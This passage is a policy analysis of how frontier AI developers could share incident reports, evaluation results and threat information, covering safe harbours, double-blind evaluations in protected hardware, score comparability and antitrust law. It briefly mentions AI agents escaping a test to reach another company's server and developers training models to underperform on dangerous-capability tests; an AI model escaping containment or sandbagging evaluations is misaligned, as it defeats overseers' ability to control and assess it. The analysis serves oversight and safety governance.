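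A should not decide alone which field belongs at which level, since it has an interest in moving embarrassing facts upwards. The investigator could review the division and move fields down over time. For example, once the maker of the shared service has repaired it and users have updated, there is little reason to keep the service's name from other developers. The investigator-only material could stay on A's computers and the investigator could examine it there, as METR's team did. That would avoid a central store, which matters because the experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warned of attacks on the reporting system.

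### Candour and later use in court

Other developers could learn most about running a test safely from the dismissed alarm, but it is also the fact that the company whose server the agents reached would most like to show a court. As Hoefer describes, a candid report may set out what failed, when the reporting company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

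Fear of lawsuits has not stopped developers from disclosing any incidents at all. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. But that fear may affect what developers leave out. OpenAI excluded its safeguards and its own response from the scope of METR's investigation, and a plaintiff would most want evidence about those subjects. OpenAI may have had other reasons, since its internal investigation was still under way.

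*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from IAPS, another think tank, proposes a safe harbour that would protect companies from legal liability for taking part in a reporting scheme. If the safe harbour only stopped courts and regulators from using the report as evidence against A, the other company could still sue and demand the engineer's original message. A's lawyers would then worry less about writing the report, but just as much about the facts in it. If the other company could read the report, it would also know which message to ask for, so the law would also have to keep the investigator's file confidential.

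A broad safe harbour would free A from liability for the incident itself. A would then have much less reason to hide anything, but it would also have less reason to prevent the next escape, and the other company, which had no part in the test, would have to bear its own losses. These drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefit, especially when developers are already disclosing some incidents without this protection. European aviation law is narrower. It limits what employers and authorities may do with a report but leaves other people free to sue.

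A narrow safe harbour should also have conditions. A company could lose it by reporting late, deleting records or leaving out something it knew. IAPS suggests penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors who could help detect it. The protection would still have gaps, because a California law cannot control what a German court does with a report, and customers could still leave.

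GovAI's suggested pilot is a good idea because nobody knows how much more companies would disclose. The total number of reports would be a poor measure of success, since companies could send many harmless ones. Counting the reports that explain what staff knew and when would be more informative.

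## Capability evaluations: comparing results without revealing tests or models

A capability evaluation can show what a model is able to do before its developer releases it, whereas an incident report describes what a model has already done. If one developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, other developers have good reason to test theirs, and all of them need to know whether their results are comparable. To find out, someone has to give the same test to several companies' models. This is difficult because developers will not hand over their models and the owners of good tests will not disclose the questions.

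### Why each side keeps its secret

A developer mainly protects its model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy could run the model without its safeguards or sell a rival service. Some evaluators get direct access to weights for particular safety tests. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy just so the evaluator could keep its questions secret.

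The evaluator keeps its questions secret so that models cannot train on them and score too high. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. A leak can also make a score too low. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer could train its model to underperform on tasks it knows are in the test. A score that is too low is the bigger worry on a test of dangerous abilities, because it may let the developer release the model without expensive safeguards.

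Publishing only some of a test's questions gives limited protection. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), warns that developers could use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. The test's owner would therefore have to keep a large share of the questions private.

### Whom the two sides have to trust

| Arrangement | Who could see the questions | Who could see the weights | What the arrangement depends on |
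|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the internet, with a promise to keep no records | The developer | Only the developer | The developer's promise and its staff's care |
| Developer hands over the weights | Only the evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator's honesty and security |
| Neutral evaluator holds both | The neutral evaluator | The neutral evaluator | The neutral evaluator's honesty and security |
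| Protected hardware | Only the evaluator, if it works | Only the developer, if it works | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software |

When an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the developer's servers have to read each question to answer it. The developer can promise not to record the questions, and Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such promises and contracts have long kept test questions confidential. All three work for Google, which has made promises of this kind. Trask and colleagues, who include all three, add that questions could still leak into training data by accident. The evaluator might then notice only that the next model did surprisingly well. The evaluator also cannot confirm that the model answering its questions is the one the developer sells.

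A neutral evaluator can make sure that every model gets the same test and that nobody adjusts the scores. But the questions do not stay secret if the evaluator reaches each model over the internet. To keep them secret, the evaluator would have to run the models itself, and it would then need to protect the weights of several competing companies.

Government institutes are obvious candidates to hold the tests and models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, now focuses on evaluation methods, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada considers the network's members well placed to keep unpublished test sets. Holding frontier models is a much larger responsibility, and a developer may not want to send its weights to another country's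 government.

Protected hardware replaces most of this trust with trust in technology companies. Once remote attestation has confirmed which software a protected machine is running, the evaluator sends it the questions and the developer sends it the model. This is a form of compute-to-data in which both travel. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some trust is still needed, because the cloud company and the chip maker could defeat the protection by working together, and a flaw in the software could expose everything inside.

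### Trials in protected hardware

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with other people's confidential data, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small test on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open model, in place of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. The trial showed that the parts worked together, but it could not show whether a company would trust the system with secrets, because the model and the questions were already public.

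Google did so in August 2026. Two organisations tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model: AVERI, a non-profit research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, from a reserve kept by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private questions about harmful content in a local context. In outline, an evaluation went like this:

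1. One side rented a protected machine with a single H100. This gave it the power to switch the machine off, but no view of what was inside.
2. Both sides checked the fingerprint of the machine's software.
3. Google sent in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sent in its questions and code.
4. Each side reviewed the other's code and approved the run.
5. The machine ran the test and released only the output they had agreed on.

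OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators never saw the model's weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and scored the answers to their own test.

Legal agreements and code review took more effort than computing and were the main bottleneck. Trask and colleagues put the extra processing at less than 5%, citing Nvidia, which makes the chip. Much of the legal and review work should get easier if companies reuse the same contract and software, as Catena-X's members do.

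The code under review may also contain secrets, so the designers let each side black out parts of its code. The machine guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Rebuilding Gemini from approved functions alone would have taken Google too much work, so some of its code stayed uninspected, and AVERI went ahead knowing this.

In the pilot, Google also owned the model, operated the cloud, and ran the service that signed and verified the evidence about the machine's software. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that running the verification service increases the trust placed in Google. Cloud companies are usually trusted because they have little reason to conspire against their customers, but this argument is weaker when the company's own model is being tested. Using a rival's cloud would remove this conflict of interest, but Google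 would then have to send its model weights to Amazon or Microsoft. An independent organisation could more easily take over the verification.

The pilot was also small compared with what frontier developers need. Google had already released a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in March. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of protected machines because these models are growing beyond trillions of parameters (weights). Storing a trillion parameters alone, at one byte each, would take 13 chips like the one in the pilot. Many tests of dangerous abilities last hours and let the model use tools, so the whole practice network would have to fit inside the protected area.

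The hardware also does not prove that the weights are the ones customers use, so a developer could submit a weaker version. The evaluator could guard against this by sending the same harmless questions to the public service and the protected copy and comparing the answers.

Others are working on the same problem. In June, Tinfoil (2026), which sells protected computing, described a similar "clean room" for audits, involving the think tank Pour Demain. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, partly to inform voluntary standards. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes another trial, in which outsiders studied a model's unpublished training data held by the research group EleutherAI. An evaluator could use the same method to check whether its test questions appear in a developer's training data.

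### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals can also test each other's models directly. OpenAI and Anthropic published results from such tests in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* called the exercise a rare show of collaboration. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company ran its own in-house tests on the other's models over the internet, with some of the external safeguards relaxed.

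Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. It found o3 better aligned than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse and cooperated with simulated requests for help planning terrorist attacks, designing bioweapons and making drugs. OpenAI tested how models handled conflicting instructions, jailbreaks and factual questions. The Claude models often declined to answer when unsure, so they made fewer false statements but also gave fewer useful answers.

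The companies had to trust each other, because each one's questions passed through the other's servers. Their commercial risk was limited, since customers could already use all six models and the scores revealed nothing about unreleased ones. And the tests mostly measured how the models behaved, rather than the most dangerous things they could do.

These models are now far behind the frontier, and later work has relied more on outside evaluators than on rival developers. In October 2026, METR independently assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. A rival may be better at finding faults because it builds the same kind of system, but it also gains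 customers when the faults look serious. Embedded evaluators avoid that conflict, and a developer can show them an unreleased model that it would not show a competitor.

### How one model can score 20% or 59%

Even honest scores from competent evaluators may not be comparable. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 20% of its attempts. Its chance of failing four independent attempts in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. An evaluator that counts a success if any of the four attempts works will therefore report 59%. In general:

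*score with k attempts = 1 − (1 − single-attempt score)ᵏ*

The formula works only if the attempts are independent and the tasks are equally hard. If a model always solves 20 of a test's 100 tasks and never solves the other 80, it will score 20% however often it tries. Most real tests fall between these extremes, so nobody can reliably convert one kind of score into the other without the results for each task.

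Each scoring rule suits a different purpose. An attacker can often try again, so the chance of at least one success in several attempts matters more. A bank that lets an agent make payments needs to know how often a single attempt succeeds.

Developers' own publications can compare scores obtained under different conditions. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) defines a single attempt as one without majority voting or parallel tries. For one coding test, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) averages Gemini's scores over five runs in an internal version of Google's own software. For several rivals, it generally uses published scores at their highest reasoning settings. Google discloses these conditions, but a pool that kept only the scores would lose them.

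Safeguards can change a score just as much. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It scores 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% on the questions it answered. The 30% figure describes what an ordinary user would get, while the 75% figure is closer to what someone who had stolen the weights or had a working jailbreak might get.

Results also depend on how much work has gone into the model's tools, prompts and surrounding software. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for "low elicitation" and "high elicitation" of this kind. A low score after one afternoon's work is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Results from different kinds of test can also be hard to combine. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes simulations in which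 novices attempt a sequence of steps, some with a model's help and some without. These measure how much the model improves the novices' success, which can't be averaged with a quiz score.

Small differences between scores can be due to chance. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

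A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best can also get an inflated score by chance, even if the questions are kept secret. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one developer tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. If 27 variants each had an 83% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another, the highest score on a 100-question test would be around 90%.

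### What a shared record must state

| Field | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Readers apply the result to a later version that has gained the ability |
| Tools and surrounding software | They compare a model that only writes text with one that runs programs |
| Attempts and scoring rule | They take 20% and 59% for different abilities |
| Safeguards on or off | They mistake refusal for inability |
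| Effort: staff time, computing and any extra training | They mistake a quick look for a thorough search |
| Test version, number of tasks and past exposure | They cannot separate ability from luck or memory |
| Number of model variants tested | They see only the luckiest |
| Who ran the test, and who paid | They cannot allow for a conflict of interest |

Nearly all of these fields can go into a shared record without revealing test questions or model weights. Effort is an exception, because the amount of computing and extra training could reveal something to rivals about how the developer works. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the model's developer, much like the three levels of an incident report. Rivals could be given only a broad range for effort, with the full account reserved for trusted evaluators.

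Statisticians can also put different tests on a common scale if there are enough overlapping results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version with better estimates of uncertainty. An index like this is useful for following general progress but less useful for deciding on safeguards, because a model with an average overall score might still be unusually good at biology.

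### Two loss curves on different scales

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published their pretraining loss as a measure of progress, including results from unreleased models. Pretraining loss is lower when a model is better at predicting the next fragment of a text. It describes the model before the training that turns it into an assistant or agent. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using perplexity, a closely related measure, to compare developers and inform common safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and not cross one until they could monitor their models well enough.

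Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December with his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called the article a valuable contribution and noted that developers rarely share such data. But *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that each company measured its models on its own private code, so the two scales differ. If OpenAI's loss is 0.80 and Anthropic's is 0.70, Anthropic may have the better model or just more predictable code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights.

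The shape of a trend can still be informative. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for METR. They calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. They could notice this without seeing OpenAI's code, but they could not check the figures.

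Rivals could also learn from the shape of the curves. Anthropic's chart included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, pointed out that the November model had a much lower loss and clearly beat Anthropic's best released model on a general capability score. The companies therefore revealed commercially useful information about their progress, but readers still could not tell which company was ahead.

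Loss also doesn't capture what a model gains in later training. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's capability index. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that, among models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' models.

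Protected hardware could solve the problem of different scales. A neutral body could write or collect new text, keep it secret, and measure the loss of every developer's model on it inside a protected machine. It would have to calculate the loss per character, because models split text into tokens of different lengths. Developers could then compare their models on a single measure, but they would still need other tests for the abilities that come from later training.

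### Announcing a weakness without the method

A day after Kaplan's post, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to make public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

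Companies can act on the announcement without knowing what is wrong with the old algorithms, by moving to a newer set of standards designed to resist quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. The two developers plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

But the lack of detail left other people uncertain. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. On 2 December, one US notice warned of "a significant threat", while another reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the later joint statement does not say whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin is affected. Bitcoin owners therefore could not tell whether they had a problem.

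Outsiders also could not check the result. Reports of weaknesses from two companies are better evidence than a report from one, but they may not confirm each other, because the statement does not make clear whether both companies found the same weakness. A government or evaluator with access to the details could confirm a finding for everyone else. It could also say which systems need attention first, if that would not help attackers too much.

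Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains two attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the methods put nobody at immediate risk.

AI developers could decide what to share about dangerous capabilities in a similar way. If a developer announces that its model can now break into well-defended networks, others can test their own models and delay a release without knowing how that model did it. Announcing only that a jailbreak exists is less useful, because engineers usually need to see the jailbreak to fix the model. A developer should therefore consider what recipients could do with the result alone before deciding how much detail to send.

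### Could sharing results speed up the race?

A developer that learns it is behind may spend more, test less or release sooner. It may also learn from a rival's good score that an ability is possible, even if it doesn't learn the method. That removes much of the doubt that might have made it hesitate to spend a year trying to develop the ability. Sharing evaluation results could therefore lead to more dangerous models sooner, even if every company did so for safety reasons.

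Pachocki accepts that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that the disclosure hurt the company and thanks it for the information. Giving up some of its lead makes OpenAI's motives more believable, but does not answer the objection that the same figures could help a rival catch up.

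Secrecy can also intensify a race, because a company that overestimates its rivals may rush to match a model that does not exist. Developers already advertise their best scores when they release a model, so competitors learn a good deal within months. The extra risk from sharing comes mainly from early results on unreleased models, which are also the results that would give other developers the most time to prepare.

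Pachocki's argument is stronger if sharing comes with a commitment. Developers could not keep to common limits without some way of knowing how close each was to them. So far the companies have published curves but have not agreed on a limit. A badly chosen measure could also shift competition to other methods. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards models for high-scoring outputs, and that this may be more dangerous.

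Developers could get much of the safety benefit while sharing less. A neutral evaluator could keep the test and let each developer run its model against it in protected hardware. Each developer would get only its own score. If a model crossed an agreed danger level, the evaluator could tell the other members without giving the score or the company's name. With only five or six members, they might guess the name, and they would still learn that the ability was within reach. But they would not learn how far the model had passed the level or how close any other model had come.

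## Competition, liability and trade-secret law: what rivals may share

A developer that shares an early test score can warn others of a danger, but it also reveals how its next product is progressing. Competition authorities worry about that disclosure, while the technical details of a red-team finding should cause them little concern. The legal risk rises when developers share information about unreleased models, and rises further when they agree on what to do with those models.

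### What competition authorities look for

Rivals can weaken competition without promising each other anything. Suppose developer C plans to cut its prices because it expects developer D to release a better model in March. If D mentions that its model will not be ready before September, C can cancel the price cut, and its customers then pay more for six months.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors) explain how to assess information exchanges under EU law. The assessment depends heavily on four features of the information.

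| Feature | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Technical facts with little bearing on prices or plans | Prices, capacity, strategy, features of future products |
| Age | Too old to reveal current plans | Current or about the future |
| Aggregation | Totals that hide each company's figure | Figures for one identifiable company |
| Access | An independent trustee, or a few staff with no part in business decisions | People who set prices or plan products |

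The guidelines set no fixed age at which data become harmless, but data may count as historic once their age is several times the usual length of the industry's contracts or pricing cycles. Members of a data pool should in principle see only their own data and the final combined result, which is close to how Data4Safety works for airlines.

A single message can break the law, and the company that receives it is also at risk. Authorities presume that a company takes account of what it learns from a rival unless it clearly objects. If D's release date turns up in a channel meant for attack warnings, C should object in writing rather than just ignore the message, and should keep the date away from its product staff.

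Exchanges are also riskier in a market with few companies, such as frontier AI, though rapid changes in AI products would make a tacit understanding between rivals hard to sustain. An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful if it brings benefits that consumers share, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether an exchange meets these conditions, and they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

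In 2021 the European Commission fined the carmakers BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. At regular technical meetings, the companies had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission did not object to other parts of their cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the tank that holds the cleaning fluid. AI developers could similarly agree on a standard form for incident reports, but they would risk a fine if they agreed not to build safeguards stronger than the law requires.

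### How Catena-X handles antitrust

BMW, Volkswagen and Daimler's successor Mercedes-Benz now all belong to Catena-X. Its one-up/one-down rule keeps most exchanges between customers and suppliers, so rivals rarely receive each other's data directly. Catena-X's *Data Governance Guide* (2023) adds checks for each company to carry out before it releases anything:

1. The company decides whether to reject the request outright, for example because it concerns personal data.
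2. Its lawyers carry out a legal and data protection check.
3. Its data governance staff check compliance with antitrust law, the American term for competition law.
4. A decision board approves the release, if the company's own rules require this.

The company should also log at least which partner received which data. The guide cites antitrust law as one reason to keep logs, because a company under investigation may need to show what it sent to a rival. The guide was designed for large companies, and smaller ones may simplify the process.

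A web search did not establish whether the German or EU competition authorities have formally reviewed Catena-X or the operator of its core services, Cofinity-X. These checks would still be necessary after a favourable review, because an authority can approve a network's design without knowing what members will later send through it.

AI developers would have to do most of the legal review in advance, since a warning about a new attack may be useless two weeks later. Their lawyers could approve whole categories once, such as jailbreak prompts and signs of an intrusion, and then review only messages that mention an unreleased model.

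### A neutral body that rivals own

The EU also regulates intermediaries that connect companies holding data with companies that want to use it. Under the Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, an intermediary must be a separate legal entity, may not use the data for its own purposes, and must offer access on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms.

These rules concern an intermediary's conduct more than its ownership. A body owned by the largest AI developers could therefore comply, as long as it did not use members' incident reports to build a security product or charge outsiders more than its owners. But the Act does not cover services that only a closed group uses, so a body with six fixed members would probably be exempt, while one that admitted any qualified developer might be covered. The owners could thus avoid the duty of neutrality by keeping everyone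 else out, although the public would want the body to be both open and neutral.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for data intermediaries. Registration would become voluntary, and an intermediary could keep its data service functionally separate from its other business instead of putting it in a separate company. The existing, stricter rules apply unless and until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

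Functional separation may be enough for ordinary commercial data. For AI safety records, it could allow one division of a cloud company to hold records of its rivals' failures while another division competed with them. Members could write the stricter rule into their contract even if the law does not require it. They should also give independent directors a majority on the board and bar the owners' staff from reading individual reports. The planned Standards Authority would need similar provisions if its founders controlled it.

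### When a shared secret stays secret

An AI developer can share a trade secret with a competitor and keep its legal protection, as long as the competitor has to keep it confidential. Companies often assume otherwise, but under the EU's 2016 directive and the similar American statute, information is a trade secret if people in the field do not generally know it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to protect it.

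What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. A could mark the file as confidential, name the people who may read it, log each access and require deletion. If A sent the same file to 120 companies under loose terms, a court might doubt that A had tried to keep it secret. If a recipient publishes the file, A can sue that recipient, but the information is no longer secret.

Trade-secret law does not protect A against independent discovery, and anyone with access to the model might find some of A's 400 jailbreak prompts by trial and error. It is also unclear whether the prompts' secrecy gives them commercial value, since A wants its rivals to have them. Model weights, unpublished test questions and the design of a safeguard fit the definition of a trade secret much better. To protect the prompts, A should rely mainly on its contract with B, which can restrict how B uses information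 even if it is not a trade secret.

B takes a risk too. If A sends B the design of a new filter while B's engineers are already working on something similar, A may suspect copying when B releases its own. B should keep dated records of its earlier work, or refuse the design and ask only for the attack that the filter blocks.

### The American cybersecurity exemption

The United States already has an antitrust exemption for a related kind of sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government and each other, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The legislative news site Legis1 lists three protections that would end if the law expired: immunity from antitrust claims, immunity from other claims over monitoring and sharing,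 and an exemption from public disclosure.

The law may soon expire. It lapsed briefly in 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. The latest extension lasts only until 11 December, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill.

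The main obstacle to renewing the law is opposition from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee. He has vowed to block renewal unless Congress bars the federal cybersecurity agency from countering online disinformation, a demand that has little to do with competition. The news site The Record points out that the agency and the law are not directly linked, although they share the acronym CISA.

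The 2015 law probably covers some AI records. The method thieves use to break into a developer's servers and copy a model is an ordinary cyber threat. A jailbreak might also qualify, as a way of defeating a security control. But a test showing that a model can help a novice make a pathogen is not a cyber threat in the usual sense, and neither is a near miss in which an agent exceeded its instructions with no attacker involved.

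### One bill, two very different permissions

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill applies to a list of serious AI risks, including theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons, loss of control over an AI system and AI that improves itself. It has separate clauses for two activities that public debate often treats as one.

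| | Sharing threat information | Agreeing to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| What companies could do | Exchange information, staff, software and other help | Agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI |
| Main competition concern | Business plans may travel with technical facts | The agreement itself reduces what rivals offer customers |
| Notice to the government | None | Written notice to the Justice Department's antitrust chief beforehand |
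| Explicit statement that it does not permit price-fixing, market-sharing or boycotts | Yes | No |

In both cases, companies would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve any other purpose. A price-fixing deal would fail that test even under the second clause. Recipients would also need internal controls to keep the information from being used for other purposes.

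The exemption would be a defence that companies have to prove. If a customer sued A and B for colluding, they would have to show it was more likely than not that they had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. Connector records could help. A log showing that only B's safety team opened the 400 prompts would be much better evidence than an executive's assurance.

The exemption would apply only to antitrust law, so unlike the safe harbours suggested for incident reports, it would not limit how regulators or injured customers could use the facts. A warning might increase B's liability. If A tells B about a dangerous flaw and B does nothing for three months, an injured customer could use A's message to show that B knew.

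An earlier draft was more cautious about letting companies slow AI down together. In June, Representative Bob Latta offered the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have let companies exchange information to coordinate strategies for delaying AI. The later U.S. Senate bill would let them "enter into agreements". The June draft also had companies notify both the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and either could ask a court to stop them. Under the Senate bill, companies would notify only the Justice Department, and only it could go to court.

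The Justice Department could still stop an agreement by showing that it would probably increase AI security risks overall. The department might argue, for example, that a pause by three American companies would leave a foreign adversary with the most capable model. The public might not hear about any of this, because the bill would keep the companies' notices secret.

The bill has made little progress. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a science policy tracker entry, records only its introduction on 23 July. In September, before further negotiations, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

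### Objections to a coordinated slowdown

The proposal became much more controversial in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown of AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He worried that the regulations would keep new companies out while the exemption let existing ones stop competing. Ferguson did not name Anthropic, and *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion.

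Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) also criticise the request. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call it a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks.

Competition law raises serious objections to an agreed slowdown, because it exists largely to stop leading companies from limiting output together. A pause could protect the public from a dangerous model and also protect the leaders' profits, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was the motive. In an essay discussed by the legal publication Lawfare, Anthropic says it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That condition makes the pause useful for safety, but it also turns one company's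 decision into an agreement among competitors.

The objections are much weaker when companies share an attack. If one company sends another its jailbreak prompts, both can still compete on price, quality and speed, and the recipient may release a safer product sooner. The danger is that they could use the channel for other purposes or exclude smaller rivals from it.

### Do developers need an exemption to share threats?

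Supporters of the bill argue mainly that it would reassure cautious lawyers. Even the perception that an authority might act can deter companies from working together, according to an earlier Lawfare article. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) makes the same argument and quotes Anthropic's 2024 request for official guidance on what the industry may do together.

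Companies now have less guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026, according to the think tank American Action Forum, and advised companies in the meantime to consult the statutes and case law. A company whose collaboration breaks antitrust law may face private lawsuits for three times the damage it caused.

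The sponsors mainly cite foreign copying of models to show why companies need to act together. Their summary, the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), reports that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so another developer might easily miss the same operation without a warning.

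An exemption could also help if companies are partly using antitrust risk as an excuse not to share information. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), argues that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". Google is the only frontier developer on the statement's list of endorsers.

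OpenAI, however, believes it needs no exemption. The best evidence for this is that six developers have been sharing information about jailbreaks and other threats through the Frontier Model Forum since 2025 without one. The two American agencies also said in 2014, before Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption, that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller likewise believes that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). A group that wants more certainty can ask the regulator for guidance on its plan, as an article in ProMarket suggests.

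It is hard to know how much sharing the law has prevented. The International Center for Law & Economics cites the 2025 tests in which OpenAI and Anthropic examined only each other's released models, and suggests that antitrust concerns may limit work on unreleased ones. That may be so, but the companies also had commercial reasons to keep their unreleased models from each other, and an antitrust exemption would not remove those.

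Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that the bill would keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Schnabel heads the Law Reform Institute, which endorsed the bill. Their argument for the first clause is good. Agencies can withdraw guidance, as they did in 2024, and their guidance does not stop private lawsuits. A statute would last longer and also protect companies from private lawsuits. The burden of proof would discourage companies from misusing it.

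The second clause is harder to defend as written. It would allow rivals to agree to limit "testing, or evaluation" as well as release. Those words could cover an agreement not to look for a dangerous ability, though there may be good reasons to postpone a test that could cause harm. Congress could pass the first clause now and consider slowdowns separately, with public notices and an independent check of whether a pause was still necessary. Companies with European customers would still be subject to EU competition law, whatever Congress decided.

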